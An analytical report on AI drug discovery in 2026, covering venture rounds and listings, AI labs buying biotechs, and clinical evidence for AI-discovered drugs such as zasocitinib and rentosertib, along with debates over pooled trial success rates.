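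Lanier (2026), in *Parabilis tops Kailera as biopharma IPOs surge to best H1 since 2021*, reports that private and listed biopharma companies raised $60.1 billion in the first half of the year, twice as much as a year earlier but less than the $70.3 billion of early 2024. Venture funding then slowed over the summer. Babu (2026), in *Milestone Monday*, counted five megarounds in the first half of September, as many as in July and August combined.

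### The largest AI rounds

The table lists funding rounds of $100 million or more for AI drug discovery companies in 2026. Most of the details come from Buntz, BioSpace and Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*. The table probably misses a few rounds, because it isn't always clear which companies count as AI companies.

| Company | Announced | Sum | What it uses AI for | Drug in trials? |
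|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs | November | $5 billion | Designing molecules | No |
| Isomorphic Labs | May | $2.1 billion | Designing molecules | No |
| Earendil Labs | March | $787 million | Designing antibodies and other protein drugs | Yes |
| NewLimit | June | $435 million | Finding ways to make old cells behave like young ones | No |
| Chai Discovery | July | $400 million | Designing antibodies | No |
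| Enveda | September | $311 million | Finding drugs among natural chemicals | Yes |
| Parabilis Medicines | January | $305 million | Designing peptides, which are short chains of amino acids | Yes |
| Pathos AI | October | $237 million | Planning cancer trials and choosing patients | Yes |
| Soley Therapeutics | January | $200 million | Predicting what a drug does from how cells react | No |
| Syneron Bio | April | $150 million | Designing ring-shaped peptides | No |
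| Basecamp Research | Third quarter | £104 million (about $140 million) | Designing medicines with models of natural DNA | No |
| Boltz | November | $110 million | Selling its models to other drug designers | No |

These rounds total about $10.2 billion. Isomorphic raised 70% of it, and the other ten companies raised about $3.1 billion between them. The second figure may be a little high for one year, because Earendil's $787 million covers several rounds and the company hasn't said when each one closed.

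**Chai Discovery** is the best evidence that outside investors would pay a high price for an AI drug company without a parent like Alphabet. Index Ventures, best known for backing software companies, led its $400 million round at a $3.8 billion valuation, according to BioCentury's *Chai, AdvanCell each draw $315M+ megarounds* (2026). Chai was two years old, and the round was its third in under a year, bringing its total funding to about $630 million.

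Companies have traditionally found antibodies by immunizing animals or screening huge collections of existing ones, then altering the best candidates until they work as drugs. Chai's newest model, Chai-3, designs antibodies from scratch. It is meant to produce antibodies that bind well and have the properties a manufacturer needs, such as staying stable in a vial. It can also design antibodies that attach to more than one target. Lilly, Pfizer and Novartis have all signed deals with Chai.

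Chai's round is strong evidence that investors will back AI drug companies without a rich parent. It is weaker evidence about whether biotech specialists would pay such a price for a company with no drug in trials, because Index, like most of Isomorphic's backers, is a technology investor.

**Enveda** searches for medicines among the chemicals that plants and other living things make. Its investors had more evidence to consider because the company had early clinical results for two drugs before it raised $311 million. The round therefore reflects their view of those drugs as well as of the method that found them.

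**Pathos AI** works later in the process, helping decide how to develop a cancer drug and which patients should get it. Its software agents combine clinical, genetic and biological data with news of competitors' activities. Choosing patients better could improve the Phase 2 success rate even without better molecules. Bristol Myers Squibb, which led the round, develops cancer drugs itself and has scientists who can judge the software's recommendations.

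**Boltz**, which grew out of the MIT project behind the open-source Boltz models, raised money for computing, data and staff. Bessemer Venture Partners led the round, and earlier investors including Andreessen Horowitz also took part. Customers pay to use Boltz's software whether or not their drugs work, so its investors don't have to wait ten years to learn whether they have a business. Boltz said that six of the 20 largest drug companies were partners and that usage by paying customers had grown fiftyfold since June, though the growth figure means little without a figure for usage in June.

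Boltz announced its round one day after Isomorphic announced one 45 times as large. Most AI companies can expect a round closer to that of PsiThera, which raised $25 million in November to prepare an immune-disease pill for human trials. The round included new money from the venture arm of the drug company AbbVie. PsiThera said its physics-based AI platform had helped take the drug from the first promising molecules to the final stage of optimization in four months.

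### Stock market listings

Stock market listings also gave investors in private companies a way to cash out. BioSpace counted 18 biotech listings in the first half of 2026, compared with eight in all of 2025. BioPharma Dive counted only 13, which raised a total of $4.5 billion, with a median of almost $302 million. Most of the 13 were trading above their listing price in July.

AI drug discovery companies had already begun to go public. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to choose targets and design molecules, raised about $293 million when it listed in Hong Kong on December 30, 2025. Lilly and the Chinese technology company Tencent were among its cornerstone investors, who agree to buy shares before a listing opens to the public. Generate Biomedicines, which designs protein drugs, raised $400 million in early 2026, according to New Market Pitch's *What is the latest update in the AI in drug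 discovery market?* (2026).

In June, Parabilis raised $670 million in its listing, more than any biopharma company before it. It uses AI and physics-based models to design peptides that can enter cells. But investors were probably paying mostly for its lead cancer drug, which was close to the trials needed for approval.

Iambic Therapeutics listed on the Nasdaq in October. It sold 9.4 million shares at $16, the middle of its target range, and raised about $150 million at a valuation of just over $800 million, according to pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development*. Its shares soon rose 13%. Iambic combines AI with automated laboratories. Its lead drug, a pill for breast and other cancers, was in Phase 1 trials.

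Three months earlier, private investors had priced Chai at nearly five times Iambic's valuation, although Chai had no drug in trials. They may think Chai's models are much better or its deals with drug companies will bring in more money. But the two companies also raised money differently. Chai needed one lead investor to accept a $3.8 billion valuation, and that investor probably got preferred stock. Iambic had to sell ordinary shares to many funds, any of which could have bought another biotech that week.

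Biotech listings had raised $8.89 billion in 2026 by early November, at an average of $306.6 million, according to *Milestone Monday* (Eluri, 2026), which works out to 29 companies. Generate, Parabilis and Iambic together raised about 14% of the money, or 6% without Parabilis. AI companies were therefore much less important on the stock market than in private funding, and no listing was comparable to Isomorphic's two private rounds.

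Large drug companies also paid AI companies for research. In October AstraZeneca agreed to pay insitro $40 million upfront to find new targets for liver and heart disease, with up to $1.46 billion more if the work succeeds.

### Anthropic and OpenAI buy biotechs

AI laboratories were among the most unusual buyers in 2026. In April, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, bought Coefficient Bio, an AI biotech that had been working in secret. It reportedly paid about $400 million in Anthropic shares. In October, it disclosed that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy. Mithril's programs became the first drugs Anthropic was developing itself.

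OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio the same month for an undisclosed sum. According to Dogum, OpenAI wants AI agents that can connect scientific findings with studies and drug development decisions. Anthropic has built tools for life scientists and is working on infrastructure that would let its agents take part in experiments.

These agents are built on general language models and can read papers, plan experiments and write code, whereas IsoDDE and Chai-3 predict how molecules fit together. The agents can also use specialist models as tools, so a drug company could use both kinds of AI. Enveda, for instance, has its own platform but also announced a collaboration with Anthropic.

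The purchases don't count as venture funding, so they aren't in the year's totals, but they matter to venture firms, which need buyers for their companies. Until 2026 the obvious buyer for an AI biotech was a drug company or another AI biotech, as when Recursion bought Exscientia. A laboratory may pay for a team and its models even if the biotech has no drug to sell.

However, the $400 million price is weak evidence of what a biotech like Coefficient is worth on its own. Anthropic paid in shares and held the largest stock market listing on record seven months later, so it could afford to overpay. Like Alphabet, it also had a reason to invest that ordinary biotech funds don't have, because biological research could become a large market for its general models.

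The laboratories are also new competitors for AI biotechs that remain independent. They have more computing power than almost any biotech, but lack decades of laboratory data and experience of running trials. A company that mainly sells software seems more exposed to this competition than one with its own drugs.

### How much of the money went to AI?

Nobody seems to have a reliable total for AI drug discovery funding in 2026, partly because nearly every biotech now uses some AI. Anyone adding up the funding has to decide how much AI a company must use to be counted.

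BioCentury's *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (2026) counts a biotech as an AI company if the company calls AI, machine learning, deep learning or computer vision a core part of its strategy. Such companies raised about 24% of the rounds in the first half of 2026, or roughly 88 of 366. The rule is easy to apply, but it depends on marketing, so a company can qualify by rewriting its website.

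By Buntz's stricter count, only four of the 50 companies in his August ranking put AI at the center of their pitch, and they had raised 13% of the money. He doesn't name them, but Earendil, Chai, Soley and Syneron have raised a combined $1.96 billion, which is exactly his figure for the four. So he must not have counted NewLimit, which BioSpace describes as relying heavily on AI. Isomorphic isn't in the ranking.

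Adding those two companies back changes the result a lot. The sums below cover everything the companies have raised, not only what they raised in 2026.

| Which companies count as AI companies | Money they have raised | Share of the list's total |
|---|---|---|
| Buntz's four | $1.96 billion | 13% |
| The four and NewLimit | $2.72 billion | 18% |
| The four and Isomorphic | $4.66 billion | 26% |
| The four, NewLimit and Isomorphic | $5.42 billion | 30% |

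AI companies raised from 13% to 30% of the money, depending on how two companies are counted. Isomorphic's November round would increase the higher figure.

The few totals that cover only AI companies are not much help. New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI in drug discovery market?* (2026) gives $1.53 billion across 15 deals in 2024 and $2.69 billion across 31 deals in 2025. It also reports that deals rose from 8 in early 2025 to 17 in the same months of 2026, while the money raised fell from $1.04 billion to $308 million.

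New Market Pitch sells market research, and its figures are inconsistent. Its *All the fundraising deals in the AI in drug discovery market* counts 38 rounds from the start of 2025 to the end of March 2026, but the first set of figures gives 48 for 2025 and early 2026. The $787 million that Earendil announced in March 2026 is also more than twice the $308 million given for early 2026. The early 2026 figures may have stopped before Earendil's announcement, but that wouldn't explain the difference in the number of rounds. BioCentury's figures imply more AI rounds in six months than New Market Pitch found in all of 2025.

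On a rough comparison, AI companies other than Isomorphic probably raised more in 2026 than in 2025. New Market Pitch's 2025 total is about $2.1 billion without Isomorphic. The ten other 2026 rounds in the table of large rounds total $3.1 billion, or $2.3 billion if NewLimit and Parabilis don't count as AI companies. The 2026 sums also leave out every round below $100 million. But there is no sign that the other companies' funding multiplied as Isomorphic's did.

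### A few giant rounds and many small ones

BioCentury's comparison of AI companies with other biotechs is the clearest evidence on who shared in the boom. Seven AI companies raised $200 million or more in the first half of 2026, the same number as among all other biotechs, although AI companies did less than a quarter of the rounds. Applied to the 366 rounds, this gives:

- AI companies: 7 of about 88 rounds, or 8%
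- Other biotechs: 7 of about 278 rounds, or 2.5%

AI companies were therefore about three times as likely as other biotechs to raise a round that large, but their median round was smaller. This could be because AI companies tend to be younger, and young companies raise less.

New Market Pitch's *What are the latest funding news in the AI in drug discovery* (2026), an AI-only list from June, shows the same pattern. Isomorphic raised about 84% of the money in the list's 12 most recent deals. The other 11 deals totaled about $400 million, an average of $36 million each. Half of the 12 were seed rounds, the small rounds that get a company started, so new AI companies could still raise money.

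#### Britain

British biotechs raised £2.8 billion in venture capital in the first nine months of 2026, more than in any full year from 2022 to 2025, according to Healthcare Today's *Biotech venture capital heads for record year* (2026). Isomorphic's May round provided about £1.6 billion of that. Its $5 billion November round alone would exceed the £3 billion the whole sector raised in 2021, the record year.

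The other companies raised the remaining £1.2 billion. TechRound puts the 2025 total at £1.79 billion, or about £1.3 billion without Isomorphic's first outside round. If the other companies kept up their pace for the rest of 2026, they would raise about a fifth more than in 2025.

The third-quarter total rose 44%, from £187 million a year earlier to £270 million, but Basecamp accounted for £104 million of that. Without Basecamp, the total would have fallen to £166 million.

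It is harder to say whether fewer companies were getting money. The average British deal grew from £18.7 million in 2024 to £30.8 million in 2025, according to TechRound, which implies that the number of deals fell by nearly half, from about 110 to 58. For 2026, the available counts disagree:

- The BioIndustry Association, the British trade body, found that the number of deals in the first quarter was up 67% from a year earlier, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *UK biotech venture capital rises 17% in Q1 2026* (2026).
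- The data company Tracxn found a sharp drop in the number of rounds, to 124, while the money stayed close to its 2025 level at $4.9 billion, according to The Biotech Times' *UK life sciences raises $4.9bn in 2026* (2026).

Tracxn and the trade body may disagree because Tracxn covers all life sciences and the trade body covers only biotech. The 67% rise also started from a low base, because British biotechs averaged only 12 deals a quarter in the first nine months of 2025. Tracxn's total must exclude Isomorphic's November round, because that round alone was larger. The total probably includes the May round, in which case other British life sciences companies raised considerably less than in 2025.

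Twelve British biotechs raised mid-sized rounds of £10 million to £25 million in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025, according to European Biotechnology. Funding for ordinary companies therefore recovered despite Isomorphic's success, but by much less than the national total suggests.

#### The youngest companies

The youngest companies benefited least. Biotech seed and Series A rounds raised $4.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 15% less than a year earlier, and there were fewer rounds than in any first half for a decade, according to BioCentury. The total was still about the same as in the first halves of 2019, 2020 and 2024.

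Even that sum may overstate what new companies received. Ben Zercher of PitchBook told BioSpace that many of the largest Series A and B rounds went to companies at least five years old, some of which already had drugs in trials. In Massachusetts, the average seed round fell to $4.65 million while the average Series A grew to nearly $80 million, according to *Young startups miss out on biotech venture funding rebound, MassBio says* (Wu, 2026).

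AI probably isn't the main reason. BioPharma Dive reports that many investors who might once have started a company from scratch now prefer one built around a ready-made drug, often from China. Such a drug can enter trials much sooner. Two US government programs that fund research at small businesses also lapsed between October 2025 and April 2026, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Biopharma funding rebounds in 2026, but capital flows to lower-risk assets*. Isomorphic's $2.1 billion would have funded about 450 seed rounds at the Massachusetts average, but Alphabet and Thrive were never likely to spend it that way.

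### What investors ask of an AI company

Analysts disagreed about whether investors still wanted platforms. George El-Helou of the data company GlobalData said in June that money was "strictly flowing to late-stage assets", which left early-stage platforms "stranded". Sharad Chandra Vinayak of the research firm DelveInsight told BioSpace that investors in the first half of 2026 preferred platforms to companies with a single drug, and his best example was Isomorphic.

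El-Helou's view fits most of biotech, where two-thirds of the rounds in BioPharma Dive's count went to companies with a drug in trials. It fits the largest AI rounds less well, since only four of the 11 companies in the table of large rounds had reached human trials. Those four raised about half of the money that didn't go to Isomorphic, so investors valued clinical progress but didn't require it.

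According to Eluri, investors were saying by November that they no longer backed companies just for having an AI label, and that money was moving to companies with drugs in trials. Enveda and Pathos have drugs in trials, but Basecamp, Boltz and Isomorphic raised large rounds in the second half of the year without any.

These investors' comments make more sense as a description of how they treat ordinary AI companies. Chai and Boltz had models that large drug companies were already using, and Isomorphic had Alphabet and Hassabis. A startup with none of these advantages has a harder time proving that its software is special, particularly now that good open models are free. A drug that works in patients would be more convincing, but most young AI companies can't afford to get that far without raising another round.

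Some AI companies are getting drugs from other companies instead of designing them. In November, Valo Health merged with Montai Therapeutics, another company created by the investment firm Flagship Pioneering, and added Montai's ulcerative colitis pill, which was in Phase 1, to its pipeline. A platform company can reach the clinic faster this way than by designing a new drug, but a good result for the pill would be little evidence that Valo's own models work.

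## What clinical trials of AI-discovered drugs had shown by late 2026

By early December 2026, no regulator had approved an AI-discovered drug, meaning one whose target or molecule came largely from machine learning. Dubach's *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* made the same point about the FDA earlier in the year. The closest to an exception is baricitinib, which BenevolentAI used its software to propose for Covid-19, but it was already an arthritis drug.

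Two drugs were furthest along. Takeda, a Japanese drug company, had asked the FDA to approve zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, and Insilico Medicine had begun a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib for a lung disease. Computers designed both molecules, but only Insilico also used AI to choose the target, so only rentosertib's trials test whether AI can choose targets well.

### Zasocitinib, a better molecule for a known target

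Zasocitinib treats plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes thick, scaly patches of skin. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on immune signals. The biotech Nimbus Therapeutics designed the drug with Schrödinger's simulation software. Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion upfront, nearly twice what Isomorphic raised in May.

Nimbus didn't need AI to find the target, TYK2. Bristol Myers Squibb's pill Sotyktu, which the FDA approved in September 2022, also blocks it, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Takeda to seek approval of plaque psoriasis pill*.

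Takeda compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with an older pill, apremilast, in two randomized, double-blind Phase 3 trials. Zasocitinib met every goal in both, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. After 16 weeks, more than half of the patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin, and about 30% had completely clear skin, according to AJMC (2025). The most common side effects were colds, other infections of the nose and throat, and acne. More than 90% of the patients who responded still had the benefit at week 60, according to AJMC (2026).

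Takeda then tested zasocitinib directly against Sotyktu (deucravacitinib). Gardner (2026) reported in June that zasocitinib had outperformed Sotyktu, in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. At week 16, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu, according to *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026). pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives 35% for zasocitinib and reports that the two drugs had similar side effects.

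Stein Gold, who led the trial, says zasocitinib did better because it is more selective for TYK2 and blocks one of the main signals in psoriasis for longer. The trial didn't test that explanation, but it is a natural one, because both drugs act on the same target and zasocitinib cleared the skin of 2.6 times as many patients.

A better molecule for a known target can also be worth a lot of money. Sotyktu's sales reached only $291 million in 2025, while some analysts expect annual sales of zasocitinib to peak at $5 billion if regulators also approve it for other diseases, according to pharmaphorum. HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reported that the FDA gave the zasocitinib application a priority review. The agency should decide by mid-March 2027.

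Whether this counts as a success for AI depends on the definition. Schrödinger is best known for physics-based simulation, so zasocitinib probably doesn't qualify under a strict definition that requires machine learning. If it doesn't, no AI-discovered drug has yet succeeded in Phase 3. But the trials are good evidence that designing molecules on a computer can produce a clearly better medicine. If IsoDDE really matches the physics-based methods, Isomorphic should be able to find molecules of this quality too.

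### Rentosertib, with both target and molecule from AI

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) gradually scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the disease without reversing it, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*.

Insilico's software looked for targets by combining molecular data from scarred tissue with scientific papers and patents. It ranked an enzyme called TNIK first in its class. TNIK is involved in several processes that cause scarring and inflammation, but researchers had rarely studied it in IPF.

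A second program then designed the drug. It generated molecules that could bond with one particular point on TNIK, and the design included a water-repelling group to fill a deep pocket nearby, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Insilico's own paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that getting from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months. *AI Meets IPF*, also by Insilico, puts the industry average at two and a half to four years from starting a project to choosing a candidate.

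After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, Insilico ran a randomized Phase 2a trial in 71 IPF patients at 21 Chinese hospitals. Patients took a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks and stayed on their usual treatment. The trial mainly measured safety, and patients tolerated the drug well, with rare cases of liver problems, diarrhea and low potassium.

A secondary result attracted attention, the change in forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. Doctors use this measure to follow IPF. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. A rise is unusual because IPF patients normally get steadily worse.

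This is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients. If one patient in a group of 18 gains 500 mL, perhaps because he exhaled harder on the second test, the group's average rises by 28 mL. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years.

This trial showed that AI can design a molecule that people tolerate, but it was too small and too short to establish that blocking TNIK treats IPF. McTiernan therefore goes too far in arguing that it answered whether AI can identify a target and design a molecule.

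The Phase 3 trial will test that properly in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers, who will receive rentosertib or a placebo for a year. The main measure is how fast their lung capacity declines, and the trial will also record how long patients go before the disease gets worse. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that the first patient had received a dose. The centers still have to recruit most of the patients and follow each one for a year, so results are unlikely before 2028. American and European regulators would probably also want data from patients outside China. Insilico has planned a 60-patient trial in the United States, but it is another 12-week safety test.

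If rentosertib works, it will be the first strong evidence that AI can find a good target for a disease where many drugs have failed. A failure would be harder to interpret, because TNIK could be the wrong target, patients could need a different dose, or the drug might help only some patients.

### The drugs that companies dropped

Companies have abandoned many of the other early candidates. Verge Genomics used AI to analyze patients' tissue and pick a target for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Its drug, VRG50635, never got beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). ALS is one of the hardest diseases to treat, so this failure is weaker evidence against Verge's method than a failure in psoriasis would be.

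Recursion used images of cells to identify REC-994, an existing compound, as a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. A year-long Phase 2 trial in 62 patients found the drug safe, and brain scans suggested that the higher dose might help. Longer follow-up didn't confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a critical review, says that the limited benefit contributed to a wider restructuring of Recursion's pipeline.

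Recursion continued with REC-4881, another existing compound, for an inherited disease that causes many polyps in the bowel. In 2025 the company reported that the amount of polyps had fallen by a median of 43% after 13 weeks. The trial was small and had no placebo group. But these polyps rarely shrink on their own, so the missing placebo group matters less than it would in eczema, which often comes and goes.

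Development of two early Exscientia drugs ended for different reasons. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that DSP-1181, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, appeared safe in Phase 1 but went no further. According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, the company dropped its cancer drug EXS21546 after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of this type have little effect. That decision doesn't necessarily mean the molecule itself was flawed.

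Schrödinger developed SGR-2921, a leukemia drug, with the sort of software that helped produce zasocitinib. It halted development in August 2025 after two patients died of treatment-related causes, according to IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies.

| Drug and developer | Disease | What AI or simulation contributed | Result | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, then Takeda) | Psoriasis | Molecule, by physics-based simulation | Beat placebo and two rival pills in Phase 3 | FDA decision due March 2027 |
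| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Lung fibrosis | Target and molecule | Safe, with better lung capacity, in a small Phase 2a trial | In Phase 3 |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Brain blood-vessel disease | Match between an existing compound and the disease | Safe, with little benefit, in Phase 2 | Dropped |
| Eczema cream (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Target | No better than placebo in Phase 2 | Dropped |
| VRG50635 (Verge) | ALS | Target | Failed in an early trial | Dropped |
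| EXS21546 (Exscientia) | Cancer | Molecule | Stopped early after a competitor's data | Dropped |
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Molecule | Safe in Phase 1 | Dropped |
| SGR-2921 (Schrödinger) | Leukemia | Molecule, by physics-based simulation | Two treatment-related deaths in Phase 1 | Dropped |

This sample is skewed toward the most famous successes and failures, which are what journalists and reviewers write about. It also leaves out newer drugs such as Enveda's two, whose results are too early to show whether they work.

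AI picked the target for three of the drugs in the table. Two of them failed and the third, rentosertib, is still in trials. That looks bad for AI as a way of finding targets, but ordinary drugs fail in Phase 2 about 72% of the time. If Verge's trial counts as a Phase 2 test, two ordinary drugs would both fail about half the time:

0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.52

### What the pooled success rates show

One drug's results are weak evidence of how often AI-discovered drugs succeed, so researchers have also tried to pool results across drugs. Jayatunga and colleagues, working with the Boston Consulting Group, made the first systematic attempt in 2024. They found 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015, 67 of which were still in trials in 2023, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

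*Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* reports that 24 of these molecules had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, and 21 of them (88%) had succeeded. The historical range is 40% to 65%. *Redefining drug discovery* reports a Phase 2 success rate of about 40%, on a smaller set of drugs, and describes this as about average.

PitchBook interpreted these numbers much more optimistically in a December 2025 report, which BioSpace described in *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PitchBook compared the 40% with an industry average of 29%, which made the same result look like a clear advantage for AI. It predicted that the overall chance of success might rise from about 8% to 18%.

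PitchBook's success rates match those in the 2024 study, so they appear to come from the same data rather than independently confirm it. PitchBook also noted that AI-focused companies had completed just ten trials. This must refer to Phase 2, since 24 molecules had already completed Phase 1, so the 40% probably represents four drugs out of ten.

Four successes out of ten are too few to show whether AI-discovered drugs do better than the ordinary Phase 2 success rate of 28%. The 95% confidence interval for their true success rate runs from about 17% to 69%, and ten ordinary drugs would produce at least four successes about 30% of the time. Researchers would need about 115 completed Phase 2 programs to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 40% from 28%, but only about 20 if AI doubled the rate to 56%.

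The Phase 1 result is firmer, because even the low end of its statistical range, about 69%, is above the historical average. But there are several reasons to doubt that AI explains all of the difference.

One objection is that the drugs may have been easier to develop. Bender and colleagues, cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, argue that most AI programs work on well-known biology and chemistry, where a new drug is less likely to cause unexpected harm. Companies without AI also do better when they use approaches that others have already tested.

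The definition of an AI-discovered drug was also broad. It included drugs that AI had only matched to a new disease, which made up most of the AI drugs in trials before 2020 and about 15% by 2023. Some of those drugs had already been given to people, so their developers knew much about their safety. On the other hand, about half of the molecules in Phase 1 and 2 were for cancer, and cancer drugs fail in trials more often than drugs for most other diseases, which should have lowered the success rate of AI-discovered drugs.

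Phase 1 success rates also depend on companies' decisions about which drugs to advance. A drug can meet every safety goal in Phase 1 and still go no further, as happened with DSP-1181. A young company with one drug and impatient investors has more reason to go on to Phase 2 than a large company with dozens of alternatives. A high Phase 1 success rate for AI-discovered drugs may therefore partly reflect the kind of company that uses AI.

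The IQVIA Institute's 2026 analysis addresses some of these problems. Roland compared AI-enabled programs at small biotech companies with other programs at companies of similar size, and counted a program as AI-enabled only if his team had verified that it used AI. Over the most recent three years, 75% of the AI programs succeeded in Phase 1, which he calls a substantial advantage over the others. In Phase 2 the AI programs did about as well as the rest, and too few had completed Phase 3 to analyze.

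Roland's result is the best evidence so far that AI improves Phase 1 success, though he warns that the group was relatively small. The Phase 2 result suggests that AI companies weren't just pushing weak drugs through Phase 1, because their drugs didn't fail more often in Phase 2. The comparison still can't rule out Bender's explanation, because most of the programs used AI to design a molecule for a known target.

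*Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* concludes that AI-discovered compounds move through trials at about the same rate as others, and that AI's main benefit may be faster work before trials begin.

The choice of numbers makes a large difference to the overall odds. With the 2024 study's rates for Phases 1 and 2, and Citeline's averages for Phase 3 and the regulator's review, the chance that a drug entering trials wins approval is close to PitchBook's forecast:

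0.875 × 0.40 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.177

With Roland's Phase 1 rate and an ordinary Phase 2 rate, it is much lower:

0.75 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.106

Ordinarily, 6.7% of drugs that enter trials are approved. Even at the lower estimate, a company would need to put nine or ten drugs into trials for each approval instead of fifteen. That would help a good drug company but is unlikely to end most diseases. The estimate assumes that the extra drugs that pass Phase 1 do as well in Phase 3 as ordinary ones, which nobody has been able to check.

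The high Phase 1 success rates seem unlikely to come from better choice of targets, though PitchBook suggested they might. Better targets should mainly improve Phase 2 results, which have so far looked ordinary for AI drugs.

### Wrong targets or poor molecules?

In Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026), the physician and writer David Shaywitz describes a 2026 paper he worked on with Bender about what AI can do for drug development. They modeled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage, and found that higher success in trials, especially around Phase 2, mattered most. Yet much of the AI work goes into finding molecules, well before the first trial.

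He compares this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight. AI does well when it has plenty of relevant data, a clear goal and quick, reliable feedback. Predicting protein structure was close to ideal because AI could learn from decades of measured examples. Chemists can also measure how tightly a new molecule binds within days. But finding out whether a target matters in patients takes years, and each trial gives only one answer.

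More laboratory data doesn't necessarily help. A result from one type of cell at one dose may not hold in another type or in a patient, and sometimes a second laboratory can't reproduce it. A model trained on a large dataset that combines many such experiments can therefore make wrong predictions.

On this view, most Phase 2 failures come from acting on the wrong target, which a better molecule can't fix. EXS21546 fits the argument well, as does the general pattern of strong Phase 1 and ordinary Phase 2 results, which we would expect if AI improved molecules but not the choice of targets. The argument is less convincing if many failures come from poorly chosen doses or from molecules that never reach the right tissue.

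The reply is that better molecules let companies choose better targets, because some of the proteins with the strongest evidence behind them have had no drug. The standard example is KRAS, a protein that drives many pancreatic, bowel and lung cancers. For about forty years, researchers knew it mattered but could not block it.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why. KRAS switches on when a small molecule called GTP sits in its main pocket, so the obvious drug would take GTP's place. But GTP binds to KRAS extremely tightly, and cells are full of it. To fill half of the pockets, a drug has to reach this concentration:

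drug needed = K × (1 + GTP ÷ K_GTP)

Here K is the drug concentration that would fill half the pockets without GTP, and K_GTP is the corresponding concentration for GTP. In a cell, GTP ÷ K_GTP is about a billion. A strong drug might have a K of one billionth of a mole per liter, so it would need a concentration of about one mole per liter, or roughly half a kilogram of a typical drug per liter of fluid.

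In 2013, Ostrem, Shokat and colleagues got around this by discovering a hidden pocket in one common mutant form of KRAS and making molecules that attach to it permanently. This approach led to two approved medicines, sotorasib and adagrasib.

A newer drug, daraxonrasib, works on several forms of KRAS and related proteins. It first attaches to another protein that is abundant in cells, and together they cover the part of KRAS that would pass on the growth signal. In a Phase 3 trial in previously treated advanced pancreatic cancer, median survival among patients with the most relevant mutations was 13.2 months on daraxonrasib and 6.6 months in the comparison group. The FDA approved the drug in August 2026.

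KRAS was the right target all along, and better molecules led to a treatment. This is the strongest argument for a company like Isomorphic, but its main weakness is that AI didn't produce those molecules. The review credits laboratory work and studies of protein structure, supported by older kinds of computation, for every one of the hard cancer targets it examines. KRAS is therefore evidence that finding a drug for a hard target can be extremely valuable, but not evidence about whether AI will do so more often than chemists already do.

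It also can't show how many more targets like KRAS there are. Few proteins have such strong evidence linking them to disease. If a company uses AI to design a drug for a protein whose role in disease is uncertain, the drug is as likely to fail in Phase 2 as anyone else's.

In the Boston Consulting Group's summary, *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayanth is optimistic for a different reason, expecting AI to improve Phase 2 and Phase 3 results by helping researchers understand what drives a disease and choose better targets. Such an improvement would directly answer Shaywitz's objection, but rentosertib is the only drug in the table above that could soon provide evidence of it.

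A drug may fail even if it binds tightly to a good target. MRTX1133 binds extremely tightly to another mutant form of KRAS, one common in pancreatic cancer, so a model that predicted only binding would have rated it as an excellent drug. Its developer ended the Phase 1 trial before the Phase 2 part began. The company reportedly saw no safety problem, but drug levels in patients were too low or varied too much from one person to the next.

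## October to December 2026: a $5 billion round and the wait for a first trial

Isomorphic still had no drug in human trials when it went back to investors, about five months after the May round. On October 8 Bloomberg reported early talks at a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation*). Bloomberg's sources didn't give the size of the round or name any investors. By November 4 the reported terms were roughly $5 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion, but the deal had not closed and the terms could still change (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*).

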